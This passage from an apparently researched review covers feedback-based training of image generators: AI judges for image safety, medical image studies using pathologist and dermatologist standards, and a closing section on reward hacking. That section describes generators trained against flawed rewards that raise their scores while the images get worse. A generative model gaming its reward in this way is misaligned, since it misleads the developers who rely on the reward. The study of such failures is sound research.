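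Across all seven I2P categories, the average rate fell from 35.5% to 17.1%, but the rate for illegal activity rose from 10.2% to 19.8%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their training data contained too few examples of illegal activity. The three other methods in the same comparison also raised this rate, though by less, so the test itself may be partly responsible. Kumar and colleagues measured 40.0% in this category for the very similar Stable Diffusion 1.4, which also suggests that the figure depends heavily on how researchers choose and score the images.

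SC-DPO's definition of "safe" comes from the word list and from what OpenAI taught its models about harm. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o never chose the more harmful image when it expressed a preference, but it called so many pairs a tie that it identified the safer image in only 35.3% of all pairs. It seems reliable on obvious cases but less useful for grading degrees of harm, which the cost model also needs.

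*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) gives a vision-language model a written rulebook. The system first rewrites vague rules as objective ones, then checks whether each rule is relevant to the image and whether its conditions are met. A written standard like this is open for anyone to read and change, but the model still has to recognise what is in the picture.

### Blind spots in the source

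When the same detector is used for both training and testing, researchers can miss its errors. In Han, Mohamed and Li's *ShieldDiff* (2024), the reward combined a penalty from the nudity detector NudeNet with a CLIP score for matching the prompt. After training, NudeNet detected no nudity in 97.8% of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts. If NudeNet misses some kind of nudity, such as nudity in drawings, the reward doesn't discourage it and the test doesn't count it.

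Gaps are most likely where the web offers few examples. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that CLIP-type models need exponentially more examples of a concept for linear gains in accuracy, and that they do much worse on concepts missing from their training data. Nudity is common online and often named in captions, while rare types of blood cell and hate symbols that a small group invented last year are not.

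The clearest test with generated images concerns cultural objects. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held workshops with 8 to 10 people from each of three communities: blind and low-vision people in the UK, and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They used the discussions to write a checklist for each of six objects, and an image had to meet every item to pass. A researcher and GPT-4o then applied the checklists to 50 generated images of each object.

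| Object | Acceptable, according to the researcher | Acceptable, according to GPT-4o | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (snake boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% |

GPT-4o rated images of five of the six objects too generously. It was given the checklist, so its errors came mostly from misjudging whether the image met each item. Its judgements matched the researcher's 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 43% on the shape of the boat's stern and 39% on whether the braille was valid. When GPT-4o wrote its own checklist for the braille notetaker, it required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

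Agreement of 84% sounds good enough for training, but most of the images are bad, so even a modest error rate produces many false approvals. For the drum, GPT-4o accepted 76% of the good images and 15% of the bad ones. With 10% good images, the approved set consists of

$$0.10\times0.76=0.076\ \text{good and}\ 0.90\times0.15=0.135\ \text{bad}$$

Nearly two thirds of the approved drums are wrong, as is every approved snake boat. A generator trained on the approved boats would learn to draw wrong boats more consistently. A judge that is weak on rare objects would cause the same problem with rare cells.

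AI judges can also adopt one group's standards. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, compared six AI judges with American and Chinese annotators on pictures of food, fashion and architecture. Annotators from the same country agreed well, but on one of the main questions the two countries' ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.12). The AI judges leaned towards one country's norm, and giving them a persona from the other country only partly corrected this. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that language models struggled to predict how people from different cultural groups would rate the safety of harmful text, and it cautions against replacing human safety judgements with such models.

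### Auditing the judge

A developer doesn't have to trust the judge blindly, because people can check a small sample of its labels in far less time than it would take to label everything. Johnson and colleagues' study also supports this, since 50 images per object were enough to expose the false approvals. At 30 seconds an image, a specialist would need 25 minutes to check each object's 50 images.

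An audit can also show where people are still needed. If the judge is reliable on colour but not on shape, it can mark colour while a specialist marks shape. A developer may also be able to improve the judge. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models on 8,100 images labelled as safe or unsafe. The models then picked the safer image in 92% to 94% of pairs when ties were left out, but in only 55% to 59% when ties were counted as errors. Fine-tuning took far more than a few hundred labels, but the developer can reuse the judge for many generators.

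Rare mistakes by a judge are as easy to miss as rare faults in a generator. If the judge wrongly approves 1% of the images, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none of these mistakes. The people who check the sample also need the right knowledge. A radiographer may miss an error that a specialist in the disease would catch, and American annotators may approve a picture that Chinese annotators would reject.

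Like a reward model, a judge can become less accurate as the generator's pictures change, so the developer would have to repeat the audit during training. Even with repeated audits, using a judge could reduce the number of legal but disturbing images a person has to view from thousands to a few hundred. For child sexual abuse material, the law prohibits most developers from doing this audit at all.

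## How well does this work in medical imaging, where only specialists can judge?

Medical images are legal to generate and usually harmless to look at, so specialists' time limits how many can be labelled. Some researchers have had specialists judge thousands of generated images. Others have asked a specialist only for a written checklist, or used existing expert labels for real images. Comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much of the specialist's work an AI judge can take over.

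### A pathologist judges bone marrow cells

In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) trained a model to generate images of single bone marrow cells. Doctors identify such cells to diagnose blood cancers, and good synthetic images would let hospitals share training data more freely.

Sun and colleagues trained their diffusion model on 2,048 real images, 128 for each of 16 cell types. The model takes a cell type as input instead of a written prompt, because existing vision-language models couldn't handle the technical vocabulary. They also tried fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, but it gave the cells an artistic style that an expert couldn't accept as real bone marrow.

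Many of the cells the model generated looked realistic but were biologically wrong. An expert pathologist checked 3,936 generated cells against seven criteria: cell size, the shape and size of the nucleus, the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm, the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm, the pattern of DNA in the nucleus, and two kinds of small particle, inclusions and granules. The correct features depend on the cell type. For example, a band neutrophil has a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, while a segmented neutrophil has a nucleus with several lobes.

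A cell that failed on any criterion counted as implausible. To save time, the pathologist recorded only the verdict, not the reason. Even so, at 30 seconds an image, the work would have taken about 33 hours. Only 1,484 cells (38%) passed, including 14% of the basophils, a rare type of white blood cell.

### From verdicts to fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict the pathologist's verdicts. A network that can already distinguish cell types turns image $x$ into an embedding. A smaller network combines this embedding with the intended cell type $c$ to estimate $q(x,c)$, the chance that the pathologist would reject the image.

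The real images supplied extra labels without taking more of the pathologist's time. The program gave each real cell a random type and marked it implausible if the type was wrong. With 16 types, about 1,920 of the 2,048 real cells would get a wrong type and 128 the right one. These examples teach the reward model to detect when a cell doesn't match its assigned type. But real cells are all correctly formed, so only the pathologist's labels can teach it about malformed ones.

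The last step fine-tunes the generator by minimising

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}\big[(1-q(x,c))\,\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]\;-\;\beta_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]$$

In a diffusion model, the usual denoising error replaces $-\log p_\theta$. Training then proceeds as usual, except that each synthetic image is weighted by its predicted plausibility. A cell with a 10% chance of rejection has a weight of 0.9, and one with a 90% chance has a weight of 0.1. The real images, weighted by $\beta_r$, keep the generator from drifting away from real cells.

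The paper's printed formula has $q$ where this one has $1-q$. The paper labels implausible images 1, so the printed version would train the generator mainly on its worst cells. The results show that the researchers can't have done this.

This method gives little weight to rejected images, whereas D3PO makes the steps that produced them less likely. The pathologist finishes labelling before fine-tuning starts, so there is no wait for a specialist between rounds.

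### Three quarters of the cells pass

An expert pathologist judged 400 new cell images from the original model and 400 from the fine-tuned one, with 25 of each cell type in each set. The share of plausible cells rose from 21% to 75%. Every type improved, but basophils went from 16% to 100%, while monocytes, another white blood cell, went only from 12% to 40%.

The size of the gain is uncertain, because 21% of the original model's cells passed in the later test but 38% had passed in the first round of labelling. For one type, the myelocyte, 131 of 256 cells passed in the first round and only 2 of 25 in the later test, a difference too large to be chance. The pathologist probably became stricter in between, or a different pathologist judged the later test. Sun and colleagues also don't say whether the judge knew which model had drawn each cell. Even measured against 38%, fine-tuning doubled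 the share of plausible cells.

Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on synthetic images alone to identify the 16 cell types, then tested it on 512 held-out real images. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of cells assigned to a type that belong to it with the share of that type's cells that the classifier finds.

| Images used to train the classifier | F1 on real cells |
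|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's labels only | 71.8 |
| Synthetic, pathologist's labels plus real cells with random types | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The automatic feedback came from a network that checks whether a cell looks like the intended type. It has no information about what makes a cell of the right type malformed, which probably explains why the feedback helped so little. The pathologist's labels and the free ones together closed about four fifths of the gap to real data.

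The synthetic cells also became more varied. Coverage, the share of real cells that have a similar synthetic one, rose from 57% to 85%, whereas HERO had made its images slightly less varied. Continued training on real cells of every type may have helped.

The classifier did much better with only 10% of the pathologist's labels than with no feedback, and it improved further with 50% and 100%. Sun and colleagues show this in a graph without giving exact numbers. Ten percent is about 394 labels, or 25 per cell type, which would take a specialist a little over three hours. A few hundred expert judgements can therefore help considerably, at least on a narrow task where a good classifier of cell types already exists.

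The images are only 64 by 64 pixels. Images of 512 by 512, the usual size in later medical work, could reveal faults in the nucleus that nobody can see at the lower resolution. All the slides showed normal bone marrow from one medical centre, so it is unclear how well the method would work for the abnormal cells of a patient with leukaemia.

A quarter of the cells are still implausible, so somebody would have to check each one before using it for teaching. The first round of labelling already produced 1,484 approved cells, so a hospital that needs only a few hundred could use those and skip the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is more useful to a hospital that needs many thousands of cells or wants to train a classifier, because some wrong images do less damage in training a classifier than in teaching.

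Feedback also added a distinction that the original labels lacked. The 16 cell types grouped band and segmented neutrophils together, although a high share of band cells can be a sign of acute infection. After the pathologist labelled examples of both, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the generator to draw either kind on request, with an accuracy of 72% on the two new classes. The original images already included both kinds, so the new labels only had to separate them.

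### CRAFT: rewards without a specialist's verdicts

In *CRAFT*, Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026) tried to improve generated medical images without asking a specialist to judge any during training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on chest X-rays, microscope images of breast tissue, photographs of the retina and photographs of 20 skin conditions. The training sets ranged from 454 retinal photographs to 3,100 skin photographs, and every image came with a diagnosis.

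GPT-4o first writes two kinds of text. One describes a particular training image. GPT-4o also receives the diagnosis, so that it won't describe signs of some other disease. The other text is a checklist that applies to every case of the disease. For an enlarged heart, for instance, the heart's shadow must be wider than half the rib cage. Fine-tuning then raises the average of four rewards:

$$r=\tfrac14\Big[\cos\big(E(\hat x),E(d)\big)+\cos\big(E(\hat x),E(k)\big)+\log p(y\mid \hat x)+\cos\big(E(\hat x),E(x_{\text{real}})\big)\Big]$$

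Here $\hat x$ is the generated image and $E$ is the embedding from MedSigLIP, Google's medical vision-language model. The first term measures how well the image fits the description $d$, and the second how well it fits the checklist $k$. The third is the log-probability of the correct diagnosis $y$ according to a simple classifier trained on real images. The fourth measures how similar $\hat x$ is to the real image that GPT-4o described, which is meant to prevent exaggerated signs of disease.

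All four reward terms change smoothly with the pixels, so the program can calculate directly which change to the weights would raise the reward. It calculates this through the last denoising step only and updates the generator with LoRA. The generator also continues to train on ordinary denoising of real images, which gets a fifth of the total weight in the training objective.

Chung and colleagues scored the results with other networks, so that the scores wouldn't simply repeat MedSigLIP's errors. The main score uses the same four measures, but with embeddings from SigLIP, a general-purpose relative of MedSigLIP, and a newly trained classifier. For skin images and chest X-rays, they repeated the scoring with MetaCLIP2, from a different model family, and CRAFT still came first. Using separate networks can't reveal mistakes in the checklists, though, because training and scoring use the same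 ones.

### How many images fall below the threshold

For each dataset, Chung and colleagues set a threshold so that 25% of the real images fall below it. The table gives the share of generated images below that threshold. The last column gives the share of CRAFT's images in which the scoring classifier detected the wrong disease.

| Images | Strongest other method | CRAFT | CRAFT's images with a wrong diagnosis |
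|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 54.2% | 48.7% | 48.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 68.9% | 60.8% | 62.5% |
| Breast tissue | 86.8% | 52.1% | 51.4% |
| Retina | 89.8% | 77.0% | 15.8% |

CRAFT lowered the share of images scoring below the threshold on all four datasets, but that share is still around half or more. In the first three rows, the last two columns are almost equal. A wrong diagnosis apparently lowers an image's score by a quarter of a point, far more than the other measures usually vary, so the threshold mostly separates images the classifier diagnosed correctly from those it didn't. The classifier is unreliable even on real images, correctly diagnosing only 51% of the chest X-rays and 75% of the breast images. For retinal images, the threshold is so high that most correctly diagnosed images fall below it too.

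The large drop in the share of breast tissue images below the threshold overstates the improvement. With plain LoRA fine-tuning, 89.0% of the images were below the threshold, yet the classifier diagnosed 47.7% of all images correctly, close to the 48.6% for CRAFT. The average scores were also close, at 0.402 for LoRA and 0.417 for CRAFT. Many images that the classifier already recognised must have moved from just below the threshold to just above it.

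The threshold is also somewhat unfair to generated images, because the program compares a real image with itself and so gives it a perfect similarity score.

Marks from Lingshu, a medical AI model that was not used in training, give better support for the gain on breast tissue. When Lingshu marked the images against the checklists, the pass rate for breast tissue rose from 69% with plain fine-tuning to 81% with CRAFT. The rate also rose from 48% to 57% for chest X-rays and from 91% to nearly 100% for retinas. For skin, it rose only from 58.0% to 58.6%, although CRAFT's average score there had gone up by about a tenth.

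In one test, two physicians each ranked chest X-rays from the competing methods for 100 cases, without knowing which method had produced which image. CRAFT came first in 67% of cases, while random rankings would put each method first in at most 25%. This is good evidence that CRAFT's X-rays are better than the other methods'. But the physicians only ranked the images and didn't say how many they would accept. Chung and colleagues describe them as medical doctors, not as radiologists, so a specialist might have noticed other faults.

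CRAFT may be most useful where even real images are rare. In a test with ten training images per class, its average score on chest X-rays was 0.353, about the same as plain fine-tuning achieved with the full set of 495 images (0.354).

Because the fourth reward favours similarity to a particular patient's image, Chung and colleagues also checked for copies of the training images. One detection method flagged two of 200 chest X-rays as near-duplicates, the same number as for plain fine-tuning, and none in the other datasets. They note that this does not formally guarantee privacy.

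### A dermatologist writes the checklists

In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a specialist more influence than CRAFT did, without asking for thousands of verdicts. For each of the same 20 skin conditions, a dermatologist designed a five-item checklist covering the lesion's location, type, shape and size, colour, and texture. In erythema multiforme, for example, the marks should look like a bull's-eye and measure one to three centimetres.

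The generator starts from a real photograph of one disease, adds some noise and turns it into a picture of another disease, leaving most of the body part unchanged. It makes two versions, and GPT-4o marks each against the checklist. The image with more ticks is preferred if it has at least three. Training uses D3PO's loss and draws new pairs from the current model in every round, so this is online feedback with an AI judge. GPT-4o marked 1,024 pairs, but only 397 had a clear winner, because in the rest both images passed or both failed.

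Medical experts then graded 200 images from each version of the generator. The share meeting at least three of the five criteria rose from 18.5% before feedback to 55.5% afterwards. Wang and colleagues also used the same feedback to train a reward model and fine-tune the generator against it, much as Sun and colleagues had done. That raised the share to only 38.9%, so with about a thousand pairs, training on them directly worked better.

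The 55.5% isn't comparable with the 75% for bone marrow cells. The pathologist rejected a cell for a single fault, whereas a skin disease image could have two faults out of five and still count as a success. The dermatology model would do considerably worse by the stricter standard.

Adding the synthetic pictures to 3,100 real ones raised one classifier's accuracy across the 20 conditions from 29.3% to 38.3%. The benefit levelled off after about 512 pairs. Accuracy reached only 32.8% when a single sentence per disease replaced the checklist's five items. The AI judge and the training method were the same in both cases, so the dermatologist's extra detail accounts for more than half of the gain.

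CRAFT seems to draw on some of this detail. Its skin checklists repeat much of the dermatologist's wording, including the "dry, coarse, sandpaper-like surface" of actinic keratosis, a patch of skin damaged by the sun. So for skin at least, CRAFT probably doesn't test what AI can do without a specialist.

Wang and colleagues also made the task easier by picking diseases with many images and clear descriptions from sources such as the Mayo Clinic. An AI model may well write a good checklist for psoriasis because doctors have already published one. For a rare disease that few doctors have described, a specialist would have to supply the knowledge.

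### Measurements in place of a judge

Tyagi, Prathosh A.P. and Mausam (2026), in *Compositional Reward Models for Conditional Medical Image Generation*, use automatic measurements as rewards. Their generator takes a mask, which is a map of where each structure belongs, and produces a realistic image to fit it. For images of cells, the program first compares the colour with that of real cells, then the texture. Finally, a network trained on experts' annotations checks whether the cells are in the positions marked on the mask.

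Each measurement counts fully only if the earlier ones went well. With $K$ measurements $r_1,\dots,r_K$, all between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\,G_k,\qquad G_1=1,\qquad G_k=\max\big(0.1,\;r_1r_2\cdots r_{k-1}\big)$$

Suppose an image scores 0.2 for colour, 0.5 for texture and 0.9 for position. A simple average gives 0.53. The formula gives

$$\frac{0.2+0.5\times0.2+0.9\times0.1}{3}=0.13$$

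because good positions earn little while the colour is wrong. An image with 0.9 for colour, 0.5 for texture and 0.2 for position has the same simple average but gets 0.48. This stops the generator from making up for a basic fault by doing well on another measurement.

An experiment on biopsies for coeliac disease shows why one overall number can be a poor reward. The disease flattens the villi, the finger-like folds of the gut lining, so doctors measure the ratio of the villi's length to the depth of the crypts between them. When Tyagi and colleagues rewarded the generator only for getting this ratio right, it added partial villi and misplaced the points where villi begin. The table shows how well a measuring network performed on real biopsies after training with each set of synthetic images.

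| Training images | Average error in the ratio |
|---|---|
| Real only | 24.8% |
| Real and synthetic, no reward training | 22.2% |
| With a reward for the ratio only | 18.9% |
| With three rewards added together | 21.4% |
| With three rewards in sequence | 17.2% |

The advantage was less clear for skin lesions. Accuracy rose from 53.4% with real images alone to 64.0% with the full method, but it was 63.0% with a single reward and 65.1% with the three measurements in another order. The chosen order, however, gave the best F1 score, which counts the three diagnoses equally.

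The tests on real images show that the synthetic ones are useful for training other networks, but not that they are medically correct, since a network can learn something useful from pictures that a pathologist would reject. No specialist judged the generated images. The method also needs a lot of expert work in advance. Someone had to mark the villi and crypts in more than a thousand real biopsies, which takes far longer per image than a yes-or-no judgement. The method therefore suits a hospital that already has such annotations.

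*JustLLMGRPO* (2026) describes another use of automatic rewards, for chest X-rays. Training leaves the image generator unchanged and updates only a language model that rewrites the prompts. A new prompt earns a reward if its image scores better than the image generated from the original prompt with the same starting noise.

### How much of the specialist's work can AI do?

The four main experiments used expert knowledge at different stages:

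| Study | Source of the medical standard | Judge during training | Human check of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | a pathologist's seven criteria | the pathologist, then a reward model | 75% of 400 cells plausible |
| Wang and colleagues | a dermatologist's checklists | GPT-4o | 55.5% of 200 images met at least three of five criteria |
| Chung and colleagues | AI-written texts and diagnoses of real images | MedSigLIP | ranked first in 67% of 100 X-ray cases |
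| Tyagi and colleagues | experts' annotations of real images | automatic measurements | none |

The human checks measure different things, so the table doesn't show which method produces the most accurate images. None of the four studies compares a specialist with a modern AI judge on the same generator. Sun and colleagues come closest, and their pathologist's feedback easily beat the automatic feedback, but the latter came from a simple 2023 classifier. A direct comparison would take fairly little effort if the pathologist's 3,936 verdicts are still available. Researchers could have a current vision-language model apply the seven criteria to the same cells, fine-tune one generator on each set of labels, and ask a pathologist to judge images from both without knowing which generator made them.

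There is better evidence for dividing the work between the dermatologist and GPT-4o. The dermatologist's checklists contain 100 items in total, and GPT-4o used them to make more than 10,000 marks. Those marks must have been reasonably accurate, because the experts' ratings of the images also rose. By the end of training, GPT-4o credited the average image with 3.0 of the five items, which fits the experts' finding that just over half of the images had at least three. But GPT-4o and the experts could agree on the average and still disagree about many individual images. In the earlier tests on cultural objects, most of the drums that GPT-4o approved were wrong.

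The specialist is harder to replace in the final check. On skin images, CRAFT's own score improved clearly while Lingshu's assessment showed almost no change, and only a dermatologist could say which was closer to the truth. This check takes much less time than labelling for training. At 30 seconds an image, judging 400 images takes about three hours and 20 minutes. Marking each image as a pass or fail would also give a failure rate, which neither a ranking nor an average similarity score can provide.

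### Specialist images outside medicine

There is much less evidence for other fields. Chung and colleagues expect their method to extend to satellite images, materials science and industrial inspection, but they tested none of these. Satellite images would be a reasonable next step, since experts could write a checklist of how a flooded field or a damaged runway should look from above. But the checklist would help little if the judging model has seen few such images. The earlier censoring experiment also gives reason for caution, because many of its engineering drawings still had bad connections after two rounds of labelling.

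More research exists on images that only people from a particular culture can judge well. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected 10,911 ratings of 3,637 generated images from people in or from ten countries. Images from four then-leading generators missed the raters' expectations 44% of the time. Some of these expectations were not stated in the prompt, such as that a picture of a Hindu wedding should include a sacred fire. Existing automatic scores agreed poorly with the raters, so training against those scores would probably not fix these mistakes.

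Raters judging the same image also disagreed, even though they came from the same country. Their agreement on how well an image matched its prompt was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A malformed nucleus is an error by a shared medical standard, but people from one country can reasonably differ about what a family dinner looks like. A checklist from one cultural expert would hide those differences.

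Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model on about 70% of 3,323 pairs drawn from these images and ratings. It picked the culturally preferred image 83.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o. They had removed pairs with nearly equal human scores, which made the task easier for both models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better. Still, roughly 2,300 pairs labelled by people who knew the culture were enough for a small model to beat a much larger general one. Chang and Chen suggest using their model's score to fine-tune image generators, but they tested only how well it judges finished images.

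## What goes wrong when training pushes hard on a reward learned from few labels?

A reward model can score most images accurately and still be a bad target for training, because every reward model scores some images too high. Training makes high-scoring images more common, so it favours the ones scored too high. The result is reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls. Reward models trained on fewer labels usually make larger errors, so the risk is greatest where labels are scarce.

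### Picking the best of 100 images

Suppose an image's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error. Both follow bell curves centred on zero, the quality with variance 1 and the error with variance $\sigma^2$. A program generates 100 images and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so for the chosen image

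$$\text{expected score}=2.51\sqrt{1+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{expected quality}=\frac{\text{expected score}}{1+\sigma^2}$$

The second formula uses a result from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). For errors of this kind, expected quality is the score multiplied by quality's share of the total variance.

| Error variance | Score of the chosen image | Its true quality |
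|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

A developer who saw only the scores would pick the reward model with the largest errors. If the errors came only from random noise in the labels, their variance would be roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so reducing it from 4 to 1 would take about four times as many labels.

The example leaves out the worst part of the problem, which is that harder selection can lower true quality in practice. In the example, harder selection always helps a little. With an error variance of 4, the highest-scoring of 10,000 images has a true quality of about 1.7, compared with 1.1 for the highest-scoring of 100.

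Gao and his colleagues showed this with language models. A large reward model played the part of the human and labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers could therefore measure "true" quality at any point. When they selected the best of $n$ answers, it followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the output from the original model's. Quality peaks at $d=a/2b$, and beyond $d=a/b$ the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. There, the errors are systematic. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep favouring length when the answers are already too long.

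### How far a few labels can go

In these experiments, reward models of every size barely beat chance when they had fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. HERO worked with 512 labels, so this threshold doesn't apply everywhere. But HERO's reward covered a single prompt, while these reward models had to learn preferences about all kinds of requests. A few hundred labels may therefore be enough for one narrow fault, but far too few for a general standard of safety.

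Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula for the effect of the number of comparisons $M$. The best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that training may spend. The limit from $M$ has a simple explanation. In their mathematical model, labels for one output reveal nothing about any other, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ outputs. So nobody can do better than choosing the best of those $2M$.

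For 500 comparisons, $\log M$ is about 6.2, and for 500,000 it is about 13.1. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a thousand times as many labels would raise the achievable gain by only 45%. A small dataset can therefore be very useful, but training has to stop much sooner, because moving further from the base model adds risk and no more gain.

The formula fitted experiments on language models with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A version with $\log M$ instead of $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted almost as well, and under that version the gain would more than double. Nobody has run the same test on image generators.

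A small dataset is also vulnerable to a single misleading label. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a poor option winning one comparison by chance can badly mislead many methods that train directly on preference pairs, even if the data covers the good options well. This could happen with a rare cell type that a specialist has judged only once or twice.

### Different rewards, different faults

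Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro against several rewards and examined the resulting images. Janus-Pro builds an image piece by piece, whereas diffusion models remove noise, but both develop similar faults.

| Reward | What it measures | Typical faults after training |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | human preference | garish colours, misplaced or missing objects |
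| Grounding DINO | whether a detector finds the requested objects | bare scenes with the object in the middle, little variety |
| ORM | whether a vision-language model thinks the image fits the prompt | much the same as for the detector |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together | both | colours still too strong, scenes still unrealistic |

All four also produced broken structures, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

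*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that diffusion models trained on GenEval alone often drew the requested objects correctly but left out the background. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a reward model gave higher scores to pictures with people in them, so the generator sometimes added people nobody had asked for. Its pictures also drifted towards anime. The reward and a separate check with PickScore rose together early in training, but PickScore later stalled or fell.

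### Why combining rewards helps only partly

Averaging several reward models cancels errors they don't share. Suppose two models each have an error variance of 4, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{4(1+\rho)}{2}$$

If the errors are unrelated, this is 2, and the true quality of the best of 100 images rises from 1.1 to 1.4. Averaging changes nothing if the errors are identical.

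Different rewards seem to make largely the same errors on broken structures. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one visibly faulty one, and checked which image each reward scored higher. HPSv2 scored the sound image higher in 53% of pairs, and ImageReward, the best existing reward, did so in 68%. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. If two rewards both fail to penalise an extra arm, adding them together won't discourage extra arms either.

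Some rewards also predict people's preferences much less accurately than others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP predicted people's choices 60% of the time on good-quality images, compared with about 88% for the two best reward models they tested. After 400 steps of training against CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but two scores for human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Changing the weights in a mixture of four rewards didn't solve the problem.

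Their alternative sets a separate target for each prompt. Before training, the program generates 50 images per prompt and finds those that no other image beats on every reward. Training then moves the generator towards the scores of those images, rather than towards the same maximum for every prompt. If GPT-4o detects early signs of damage, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. The last stage uses only the two strong rewards and allows the targets to rise.

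Human experts preferred the resulting images to the base model's in 76% of comparisons, and to those from one of the weighted mixtures in 80%. This is good evidence that the method improves general image quality. But it depends on strong reward models and an AI judge that can detect the damage, and a specialist domain may have neither.

### A reward made from about 200 images

Hong's group also built ArtifactReward, a reward that targets visible faults, from about 200 generated images labelled as sound or faulty. They used the labels to improve the question given to the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without changing the model's weights.

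The first version of the question simply asked whether the image contained unrealistic artefacts. The program finds images for which the answer is wrong, has a language model work out why, and tries new wordings. It keeps the wordings that best predict the labels and repeats the process. One final version names irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of the answer "no":

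$$r=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

ArtifactReward scored the sound image higher in 80% of the 202 pairs. If some of these images were also used to choose the question, that figure is too high.

Adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards improved realism, as judged by GPT-4o, in every combination the researchers tried. In the larger version of Janus-Pro, training against HPSv2 alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475, while training against both rewards raised it to 0.661. The aesthetics score fell from 0.653 to 0.582, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colours.

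Two hundred labels were enough because the vision-language model could already recognise a duplicated arm once the question was clear. A better question wouldn't help with a malformed nucleus that the model can't recognise. Someone must also know the faults beforehand to collect examples of them. ArtifactReward can itself be hacked, because it still chose the faulty image in 39 of the 202 pairs.

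### General rewards and chest X-rays

The damage can be much worse when the reward model learned from a different kind of picture. *JustLLMGRPO* compares its trained prompt writer with training the generator itself, Sana, which had already been fine-tuned on chest X-rays.

The FID in the table measures the distance between generated and real X-rays, using embeddings from RadDINO, a network for chest X-rays. A lower FID is better. Recall measures roughly how much of the variety among real X-rays the generated ones reproduce.

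| What was trained | Reward | Distance | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | none | 54.2 | 0.614 |
| Generator | ImageReward | 80.5 | 0.009 |
| Generator | PickScore | 111.7 | 0.001 |
| Generator | CLIP score | 117.8 | 0.001 |
| Generator | HPSv2 | 138.5 | 0.001 |
| Generator | match between X-ray and text | 50.2 | 0.104 |
| Generator | mixture of three radiology scores | 59.1 | 0.080 |
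| Nothing, but a language model rewrote the prompts | none | 27.6 | not reported |
| Prompt writer | mixture of three radiology scores | 26.8 | 0.498 |

Training with any of the four general rewards made the generator worse than it had been without further training and removed almost all of its variety. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 each learned from more than a hundred thousand human choices, but these were about everyday pictures and art. The fourth, CLIP, learned from captioned pictures instead. Even training with the radiology rewards removed most of the variety.

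Training the prompt writer helped less than the contrast between 26.8 and 80.5 to 138.5 suggests. Rewriting the prompts without training already gave 27.6, because the original prompts came from medical reports and contained phrases no single X-ray can show, such as comparisons with an earlier scan. The two kinds of training also used different amounts of computing and somewhat different rewards. One of the three radiology scores uses RadDINO, the network also used to measure the distance, and no radiologist judged the results.

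Still, there is good reason to expect less reward hacking when training changes only the prompts. The image generator stays the same, so a faulty reward can change the prompts but can't damage the generator's ability to draw. Changing the prompts also can't teach the generator to draw a finding it has never learned.

### Staying close to the base model

The KL penalty keeps the generator close to the base model. With penalty weight $\beta$, training aims for the distribution

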